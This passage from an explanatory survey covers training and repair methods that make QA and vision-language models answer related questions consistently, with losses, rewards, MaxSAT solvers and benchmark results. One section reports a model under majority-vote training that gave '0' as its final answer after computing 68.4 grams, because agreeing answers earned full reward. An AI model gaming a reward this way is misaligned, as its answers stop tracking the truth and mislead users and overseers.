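Again, most of the improvement came from the data. Among the main questions the model answered correctly, the share for which it also got every sub-question right rose from 57.1% to 70.3% when the researchers added sub-questions to the training data. Having the model answer them at intermediate steps raised the share to 71.4%, and the penalty raised it to 71.5%. The penalty helped a little more on main questions with at least three sub-questions, where it raised the share from 51.6% to 52.8%.

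### A penalty for broken implications

Tascon-Morales and colleagues designed a loss that directly penalises contradictions and takes the direction of each implication into account. Suppose that statement 1 implies statement 2, and that the model gives them probabilities π₁ and π₂. The implication can be read in two ways:

- If statement 1 is true, statement 2 must be true. The penalty for doubting statement 2 is −log π₂. It matters only as far as the model accepts statement 1, so its weight is π₁.
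- If statement 2 is false, statement 1 must be false. The penalty for accepting statement 1 is −log(1 − π₁), and its weight is 1 − π₂.

Adding the two weighted penalties gives the consistency loss:

*L*_cons = −(1 − π₂) log(1 − π₁) − π₁ log π₂

The loss is zero if the model gives statement 1 a probability of zero (π₁ = 0) or statement 2 a probability of one (π₂ = 1), because no contradiction is then possible. It grows without limit as π₁ approaches 1 while π₂ stays below 1, or as π₂ approaches 0 while π₁ stays above 0.

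With "The rose is red" as statement 1 and "There is something red in the picture" as statement 2, the loss for four combinations (using natural logarithms) is:

| π₁ | π₂ | The model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Accepts both | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Accepts only that the rose is red | 4.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Accepts only that something is red | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Rejects both | 0.33 |

Accepting both statements costs as much as rejecting both, so the loss can't teach a model which answers are right. Tascon-Morales and colleagues therefore add it to the ordinary loss for wrong answers:

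total loss = *L*_VQA + λ*L*_cons

The weight λ sets how much contradictions count. Both statements come from official answers, so they are normally true in the training data. A model that accepts only statement 1 could remove the contradiction by rejecting statement 1, but this would increase its ordinary loss. Accepting statement 2 instead reduces both the ordinary loss and the contradiction loss.

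This method requires knowing which answers imply which others, and most datasets don't include this information. Tascon-Morales and colleagues used a language model, BERT, to infer it from the text. They first trained BERT on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, then fine-tuned it on the 2,000 pairs from VQA-Introspect that they had labelled by hand. They used simple rules to turn each yes/no question and its answer into a statement, and checked each pair of statements in both orders to find the direction of any implication.

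BERT identified the right relation for 78.7% of pairs, so about a fifth of the relations used in training were probably wrong. Always choosing the most common relation would have been right for about 60% of the hand-labelled pairs. BERT's mistakes often involved negation, unusual situations such as a cat typing a text message, or questions about a particular object ("Is this animal real?").

With this loss, the consistency of LXMERT, a 2019 vision-language model, rose from 76.2% to 78.8% on VQA-Introspect, while its accuracy barely moved, from 75.1% to 75.2%. Consistency here is the 2023 ratio, which a model can also raise by getting more source questions wrong, but the stable accuracy makes that explanation unlikely. BAN's consistency rose less, from 69.5% to 70.4%, compared with 69.9% for SQuINT.

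The paper also gives counts that don't match these percentages. It reports that the loss corrected 4,553 of LXMERT's 5,771 contradictions and introduced 1,562 new ones among 44,111 consistent cases. Consistency would then have risen from 88.4% to 94.4%, so either the counts cover a different set of pairs or one set of figures is wrong.

The method worked better on questions about diabetic macular edema, an eye disease. The dataset for these questions supplies the relations, so BERT isn't needed. Consistency rose from 90.0% to 95.8% and accuracy from 81.2% to 83.6%. Reliable relations may be part of the reason, but the questions also cover a much narrower subject. An earlier method that assumes entailment between the questions reached 94.2% consistency on the same data, so most of the gain didn't require the new loss.

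As Tascon-Morales and colleagues increased the weight λ, consistency kept rising, while accuracy rose slightly and then slowly fell. If λ is too high, avoiding contradictions matters more in training than answering correctly. Training with a moderate λ preserved accuracy better than flipping one of two conflicting answers at test time.

### Symmetry and transitivity in text

For questions about text, *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering* (Asai and Hajishirzi, 2020) combines extra training data with a penalty. It uses two logical rules to generate new questions about the same passage.

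Symmetry reverses a comparison. If the answer to "Would the sun appear larger from Mercury or Earth?" is "Mercury", the answer to "Would the sun appear smaller from Mercury or Earth?" is "Earth". To create such questions, the researchers replaced common words with antonyms from a human-written list, or added or removed a "not".

Transitivity joins two questions about causes and effects when the effect in one is the cause in the other. For example, if a tsunami makes wood moister, and moister wood leads to more weathering, then a tsunami leads to more weathering.

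For a symmetric pair, the penalty compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two correct answers:

*L*_sym = |log *p*(*a*) − log *p*(*a′*)|

For a transitive group, it compares the probability of the conclusion with the product of the probabilities of the two premises:

*L*_trans = |log *p*(*a*₁) + log *p*(*a*₂) − log *p*(*a*₃)|

The symmetric penalty is zero if both probabilities are equally low, so the model again needs an ordinary loss to learn the right answers. The transitive penalty is also stricter than logic requires. If the model gives each premise a probability of 0.9, their product is 0.81, and the penalty applies when the model is more than 81% sure of the conclusion, even though the conclusion could be certain for other reasons. The loss by Tascon-Morales and colleagues avoids this by penalising only one direction.

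Asai and Hajishirzi tested RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, on cause-and-effect questions (WIQA), comparisons of physical quantities (QuaRel) and comparisons of two things described in a text (HotpotQA). Violations are the share of examples that break the rules:

| Dataset | Measure | RoBERTa | With extra questions | With extra questions and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIQA | Accuracy | 77.5% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
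| | Violations | 12.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| QuaRel | Accuracy | 80.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| | Violations | 19.2% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| HotpotQA | F1 | 75.5 | 78.0 | 76.9 |
| | Violations | 65.2% | 6.3% | 7.2% |

The largest change was on HotpotQA, where RoBERTa had often given the same answer to a question and its opposite. For example, it might choose the same magazine when asked which one Time Inc. owns and which one it does not. The extra questions nearly eliminated this, but adding the penalty made the results slightly worse. The penalty helped most on QuaRel, the smallest dataset, where it reduced violations by another three points.

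Another experiment tested whether any extra data would have reduced violations. On WIQA, adding questions with some words replaced by synonyms left violations at 12.3%, so the logical rules were responsible for the improvement. On QuaRel, the synonyms reduced violations from 19.2% to 14.5%, nearly as much as the logical questions did, so much of the benefit there seems to have come from having more examples.

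Logical questions were especially useful when training data was scarce. With only 20% of the original data, the combined method raised accuracy from 61.1% to 73.9% on WIQA and from 56.4% to 70.9% on QuaRel.

Some of the reduction in violations may apply only to the generated wording, as with the VQA implications. HotpotQA and QuaRel had no matching pairs in their training data, so the same rules presumably produced both the extra training questions and the pairs used to measure violations. No separate test used implied questions written by people.

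### Rewarding agreement between paired answers

ConVLM, from July 2026, applies reinforcement learning to newer vision-language models. Jing and colleagues, who also made ConVBench, started with 5,000 photographs from COCO. GPT-4.1 wrote a pair of questions and answers for each photograph, much as it had for ConVBench. Nobody checked these questions and answers, although people had accepted only 57% of GPT-4.1's ConVBench drafts unchanged.

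The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, with about 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each question, the model generates eight answers, and each answer receives a reward:

reward = *r*_acc + 0.5 × *r*_con

The accuracy reward, *r*_acc, is 1 if the answer matches GPT-4.1's and 0 otherwise. The agreement reward, *r*_con, compares the answer with one of the model's answers to the other question in the pair. Training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

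| Model | Consistency | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.9% | 33.2% |
| ConVLM-3B | 69.3% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.3% | 32.8% |
| ConVLM-7B | 73.4% | 66.8% |

With only the agreement reward, the 3B model still reached 67.1% consistency and 61.7% robust accuracy, even though a model could earn that reward by giving wrong answers that agree.

### Why agreement didn't lead to shared errors

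Research on language models gives good reason to expect shared errors. In training with majority voting, a model answers the same question many times and gets a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 training steps, answered "0" to two unrelated science problems. On one of them, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams but still gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts agreed, so it received the full reward.

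*From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a less extreme failure. A model's answers to competition mathematics problems came to agree faster when it was trained on majority votes than when it was trained on correct answers, but accuracy did not improve to match. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), training on majority votes helps when the initial majority is right and hurts when it is wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes when such training works as an open question.

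ConVLM judges agreement differently. A program compares the text of each of the model's two answers with GPT-4.1's answer. The agreement reward is 1 if both match or neither does, and 0 if only one matches. Even the version that uses only the agreement reward therefore depends on GPT-4.1's answers, so its results don't show that a model can improve just by agreeing with itself.

This rule also explains why the training usually favours right answers. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer to the other question matches the reference. On average, an answer that matches its own reference earns *p*, and one that doesn't match earns 1 − *p*. The advantage of matching is

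*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

which is positive if *p* is above 50%. Before training, the 3B model got about 62% of individual ConVBench questions right. If it did about as well on the training questions, a matching answer would earn 0.62 on average and a non-matching one 0.38.

The results fit this explanation. With the agreement reward alone, the share of ConVBench pairs with two wrong answers fell from 8.7% to 5.4%. But this average includes pairs where the reward works in the wrong direction. If the model is right 90% of the time on one question and 20% on the other, the reward makes the correct answer to the first question less likely. A model that started out mostly wrong could end up getting both answers wrong more often.

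The agreement reward can also compensate for errors in the reference answers. Jing and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 often got both answers in a pair wrong. A model that answers both of those questions correctly matches neither reference, so it gets no accuracy reward but still gets the full agreement reward. If GPT-4.1 got only one answer wrong, however, the agreement reward penalises a model for getting both right.

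### How much came from the training data

Jing and colleagues varied the rewards, the data and the training method for the 3B model. They also tested it on V*Bench, a separate set of 191 visual questions:

| Training | Consistency | Robust accuracy | V*Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 33.2% | 64.4% |
| Full ConVLM | 69.3% | 64.4% | 80.2% |
| Agreement reward only | 67.1% | 61.7% | 75.5% |
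| Agreement weight reduced from 0.5 to 0.3 | 67.4% | 60.3% | 76.3% |
| Different training data | 49.9% | 41.7% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 72.6% | 67.0% | 57.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 73.8% | 67.9% | 76.0% |

The training data made the biggest difference. When the researchers replaced their question pairs with 5,000 examples from another training set, the model lost about 70% of its gain in consistency and 73% of its gain in robust accuracy. Some of this loss could be due to a weaker agreement reward, since the new examples may not have come in pairs and the paper does not explain how the reward worked with them.

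Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce GPT-4.1's answers, did better on ConVBench than the full reinforcement learning method. Fine-tuning has no agreement reward, so the model didn't need one to become more consistent on this test. However, the training questions closely resemble the test questions, since GPT-4.1 wrote both in the same two formats and mostly about photographs from the same collection.

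On V*Bench, reinforcement learning worked better than ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy from 64.4% to 57.7%, while ConVLM raised it to 80.2%. Most of that improvement did not depend on the question pairs, since the model reached 75.4% when trained only on the other data. The remaining 4.8 points are about nine questions.

None of the experiments trained a model on the same pairs with only the accuracy reward, which would be the best comparison for measuring the effect of the agreement reward. The closest experiment reduced the weight of the agreement reward from 0.5 to 0.3, which lowered consistency by 1.9 points and robust accuracy by 4.2. With 686 test pairs, chance could explain a difference of two points and perhaps even four.

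The ConVBench scores also suggest that ConVLM-3B became more accurate without its answers to paired questions becoming much more dependent on each other. It got about 80% of individual questions right. If its errors were independent, it would get exactly one question right in 32% of pairs, by the same calculation as for GPT-4.1. The actual figure was 31%.

Before training, the model got exactly one question right in 58% of pairs, more than the 47% that this calculation gives. Like LLaVA-1.5-7B, it probably did much better on one question format than on the other. If its errors were independent, accuracies of 86% and 39% on the two formats would produce almost exactly its original scores. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from learning to handle the weaker format.

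## Correcting contradictory answers after they are given

Another way to reduce contradictions is to leave the model unchanged and edit its answers. The simplest version is to flip one answer in each contradictory pair, which Tascon-Morales and colleagues tested as an alternative to their implication loss. They took LXMERT's answers on VQA-Introspect, found the contradictory pairs using BERT's inferred relations, and changed one answer in each pair from "yes" to "no" or the reverse:

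| Correction | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 76.2% |
| Flip one answer at random | 69.7% | 76.0% |
| Flip the first answer | 73.8% | 71.9% |
| Flip the second answer | 65.8% | 87.6% |

Flipping the second of two contradictory answers raised consistency by about 11 points but lowered accuracy by 9. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Suppose a model is given a picture of a red rose and answers "yes" to "Is the rose red?" but "no" to "Is there anything red in the picture?" Changing either answer removes the contradiction, but changing the second makes both answers right, while changing the first makes both wrong.

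Both fixed rules, flipping the first answer and flipping the second, lowered accuracy, so choosing the wrong answer to flip can't be the only problem. If every detected contradiction were real and each question belonged to only one pair, any accuracy lost under one rule would be gained under the other. But BERT got about a fifth of the relations wrong, so both answers were probably right in some of the pairs flagged as contradictory. A reasoning question also tends to have several sub-questions, so it belongs to several pairs, and a flip that fixes one pair can create a contradiction in another. This may be why flipping the first answer made the model less consistent.

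### Choosing all the answers together

A more careful method is to consider all the related answers at once, along with the model's confidence. One way to do this is to treat the task as a weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) problem. Given a list of logical conditions, each with a weight, a MaxSAT solver finds which statements to treat as true to maximize the total weight of the conditions satisfied.

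Each of the model's answers is one condition, weighted by the model's confidence. Each implication is another, weighted by how important it is not to break it. If *a*ᵢ is the model's original answer to question *i*, *w*ᵢ its confidence and *x*ᵢ the final answer, the solver maximises

Σ *w*ᵢ[*x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ] + Σ *v*ⱼ[implication *j* holds]

where *v*ⱼ is the weight of implication *j*, and each bracket is 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if not. The first sum favours keeping answers that the model is confident about, and the second favours removing contradictions.

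For example, suppose that a model answers three questions about a photograph of one bird. The confidences are invented:

- Is there exactly one bird? yes (0.8)
- Are there exactly two birds? yes (0.6)
- Are there any birds? no (0.7)

Three implications apply, each with an invented weight of 1. One bird rules out two birds, one bird implies some birds, and two birds imply some birds. The original answers break all three. The table compares them with the three sets of answers that have the highest totals:

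| One bird? | Two birds? | Any birds? | Weight of answers kept | Weight of implications kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.8 | 3 | 3.8 |
| no | no | no | 0.7 | 3 | 3.7 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.6 | 3 | 3.6 |

The solver picks the second row, which is correct. But if the model's confidence that there are no birds were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the third row would win with 3.9. The answers would then be consistent, but the solver would have replaced the model's one correct answer with a wrong one.

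The result also depends on the weights of the implications. If each were only 0.1, the original answers would have the highest total and the solver would leave all three contradictions in place. Such systems therefore need some questions with known answers to set the weights.

### BeliefBank

Kassner and colleagues used this method in BeliefBank to store and correct the answers of a language model, Macaw. Macaw answered yes/no questions based on 12,525 statements about 85 kinds of animal and plant, without any image or passage. The researchers took 2,612 constraints from existing databases of general knowledge and checked the implications among them by hand.

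Macaw answered "yes" far too often. It accepted about 98% of true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. It agreed, for instance, that a poodle is a bathroom. The solver could often detect such errors because they conflicted with several other answers. For example, Macaw said that a pine was both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as "a pine is a tree", so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

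Overall, the solver raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% and F1 from 69.3 to 85.8. The gain in F1 probably overstates what the method would achieve elsewhere, because the researchers labelled only some statements by hand and used the constraints to infer the rest. The solver therefore applied the same rules that had produced many of the labels it was scored against.

Another method adds Macaw's relevant earlier answers to the prompt. Macaw wrongly answered that a swallow has gills, but answered correctly when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. This method raised F1 to 79.5 and consistency to 81.0% without a solver. It can also spread errors. When the prompt included Macaw's earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw answered that a poodle is not a dog.

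### Inferring the constraints

Nobody can write constraints in advance for every question about every photograph. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, introduced ConCoRD, which infers them from the answers. It works in four steps:

1. The question answering model gives its two most likely answers to each question about an image.
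2. A second model turns each question and answer into a statement.
3. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, compares statements from different questions.
4. A MaxSAT solver chooses one answer to each question.

ConCoRD's objective is a product, and its logarithm is a sum like the one above. Choosing an answer with probability *p* adds β log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) to the total, and breaking a relation that the NLI model predicts with probability *r* adds (1 − β) log(1 − *r*), which is negative. The setting β controls how much weight the question answering model gets relative to the NLI model. ConCoRD ignores relations for which *r* is below a threshold.

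Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on 6,751 questions from ConVQA's cleaned test set, using LXMERT and another vision-language model, ViLT. The last column shows the results if the solver had always chosen the right answer when it was one of the two candidates:

| Model | Measure | Original | With ConCoRD | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | Accuracy | 65.6% | 70.6% | 82.4% |
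| | Perfect consistency | 36.0% | 40.9% | 57.2% |
| ViLT | Accuracy | 78.4% | 80.4% | 88.2% |
| | Perfect consistency | 48.9% | 54.8% | 69.0% |

Unlike simple flipping, ConCoRD improved both measures, but it achieved only about 30% of the possible accuracy gain for LXMERT and 20% for ViLT. For LXMERT, it corrected 576 wrong answers and replaced 238 right ones, so about 29% of these changes were harmful. Perfect consistency doesn't measure how many contradictions ConCoRD removed from sets that still contained an error.

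Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, went further with REFLEX, which has a language model generate supporting statements as well as constraints. In one example, the model accepted that both giraffes and spiders give live birth, and was more confident about spiders. REFLEX prompted it to explain each answer, which produced statements such as "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal". REFLEX then asked the model whether each statement was true and passed the results to a MaxSAT solver, which rejected the answer about spiders.

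On three sets of multiple-choice questions, REFLEX raised consistency from 86–88% to about 96%. Accuracy changed by only +0.5, +1.0 and −0.2 points. One likely reason is that many corrections changed supporting statements but not the option REFLEX chose.

### Repairing the answers of newer models

Recent work applies similar methods to newer language models, mostly without images. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, wrote 390 "case files", each a set of facts and rules about a situation such as scheduling or access control. For each of five to eight related statements, a model has to say whether the case file proves it, disproves it or leaves it open.

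The model also translates its answers into formal logic. After each answer, a solver checks whether all the answers so far can be true together with the case file. If they can't, the solver identifies a group that conflicts, and the model gets a few attempts to revise its answers.

The method raised the share of case files with no contradictions from 56% to 94%, while accuracy on individual questions changed little. The models, which included DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, still answered "unknown" 17% to 19% of the time, so the improvement did not come from giving that answer more often. However, the method allows a model to keep its answer and weaken the logical translation instead, so some contradictions may have disappeared from the formal record without any change to what a user would read. The method also gives priority to changing the latest answer over earlier ones, so an early mistake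 could force a later correct answer to change.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, repaired contradictory answers about order, such as which of two people came first or which of two cities is further east. Even DeepSeek-R1's answers about 20 figures from ancient history did not fit a single order, and the repair had to reverse about 9.5% of its comparisons.

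One of their methods gives each item a position on a line and adjusts the positions until they fit the answers as well as possible. To test it, the researchers took correct comparisons between US states and reversed some at random. The method recovered almost the right order when few comparisons were reversed, but its error rate rose steadily as they reversed more.

Real errors are often less random than this. Lin and colleagues found that many models had trouble comparing negative longitudes. If a model reversed every east-west comparison, its answers would describe a mirror image of the map and contain no contradictions to correct.

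*Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025) offers a method for correcting answers about images without retraining the model, but it deals with different wordings of the same question, not with implied questions.

### When the solver makes the wrong choice

A solver treats an incorrect implication like any other constraint. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and found incorrect rules in about 10% of cases and missing rules in about 30%. One incorrect rule was that if some animals catch their prey with trickery, and a spider is an animal, then spiders catch their prey with trickery. In another case, REFLEX answered that a human can't survive the loss of a lung because it had no rule about having a second one.

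Even correct constraints don't help if the model is confidently wrong. About 30% of REFLEX's failures involved false beliefs that the solver left in place, often because the model was very confident in them or there was little evidence against them. The solver can also introduce errors when several pieces of weak evidence together outweigh a strong constraint. BeliefBank's model correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver reversed this because rats have tails, catch mice and share other features with cats.

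An answer that implies many others is at particular risk of being wrongly rejected, because each wrong "no" to an implied question counts against it. ConCoRD compensates by giving extra weight to cases where both the answer and its implication are true. This raised LXMERT's accuracy by 0.5 or 1.3 points, depending on the NLI model, but it raised ViLT's accuracy with one NLI model and lowered it with the other.

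Comparing answers in pairs can also miss a contradiction. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, give the example of three statements about a train: it arrives at either 8 or 9 a.m., it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. Any two can be true together, but not all three. They trained a small language model, partly on question-answer pairs from ConVQA, to score whole sets of statements, and it detected inconsistent sets better than GPT-4o.

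Their model can also identify which statement doesn't fit the others, but that statement isn't always the wrong one. Suppose a model says that a desk is brown, confirms this, and then says that it is pink. The last answer doesn't fit the other two, but it is the only correct one if the desk is pink. Song and colleagues removed the images from their data, so their model can't tell whether the statement that doesn't fit is wrong.

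### The cost of asking more questions

Repair works best when there are many related answers to compare. In BeliefBank, F1 was 72.3 after the first tenth of the questions and 85.8 after all of them. When someone asks a single question about a photograph, the solver has no other answers to compare, so the system has to generate related questions itself. REFLEX generates more than 350 statements for each question.

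The solver adds little time, less than a millisecond per question for ConCoRD on ConVQA. Most of the extra computation comes from the NLI model, which has to judge each pair of statements in both orders. With two candidate answers to each of *n* questions, that makes 4*n*(*n* − 1) comparisons, or 48 for four questions and 360 for ten.

The computation required can grow even faster if a system repairs its answers repeatedly. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) corrected the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave for future events. If the model gave an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, their method adjusted both figures to add up to 100%. Each further round needs corrected forecasts for both questions, so the number of forecasts doubles, reaching 16 after four rounds.

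More rounds made the forecasts more consistent on the relationships that the method corrected, but Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in consistency on other relationships or in accuracy.
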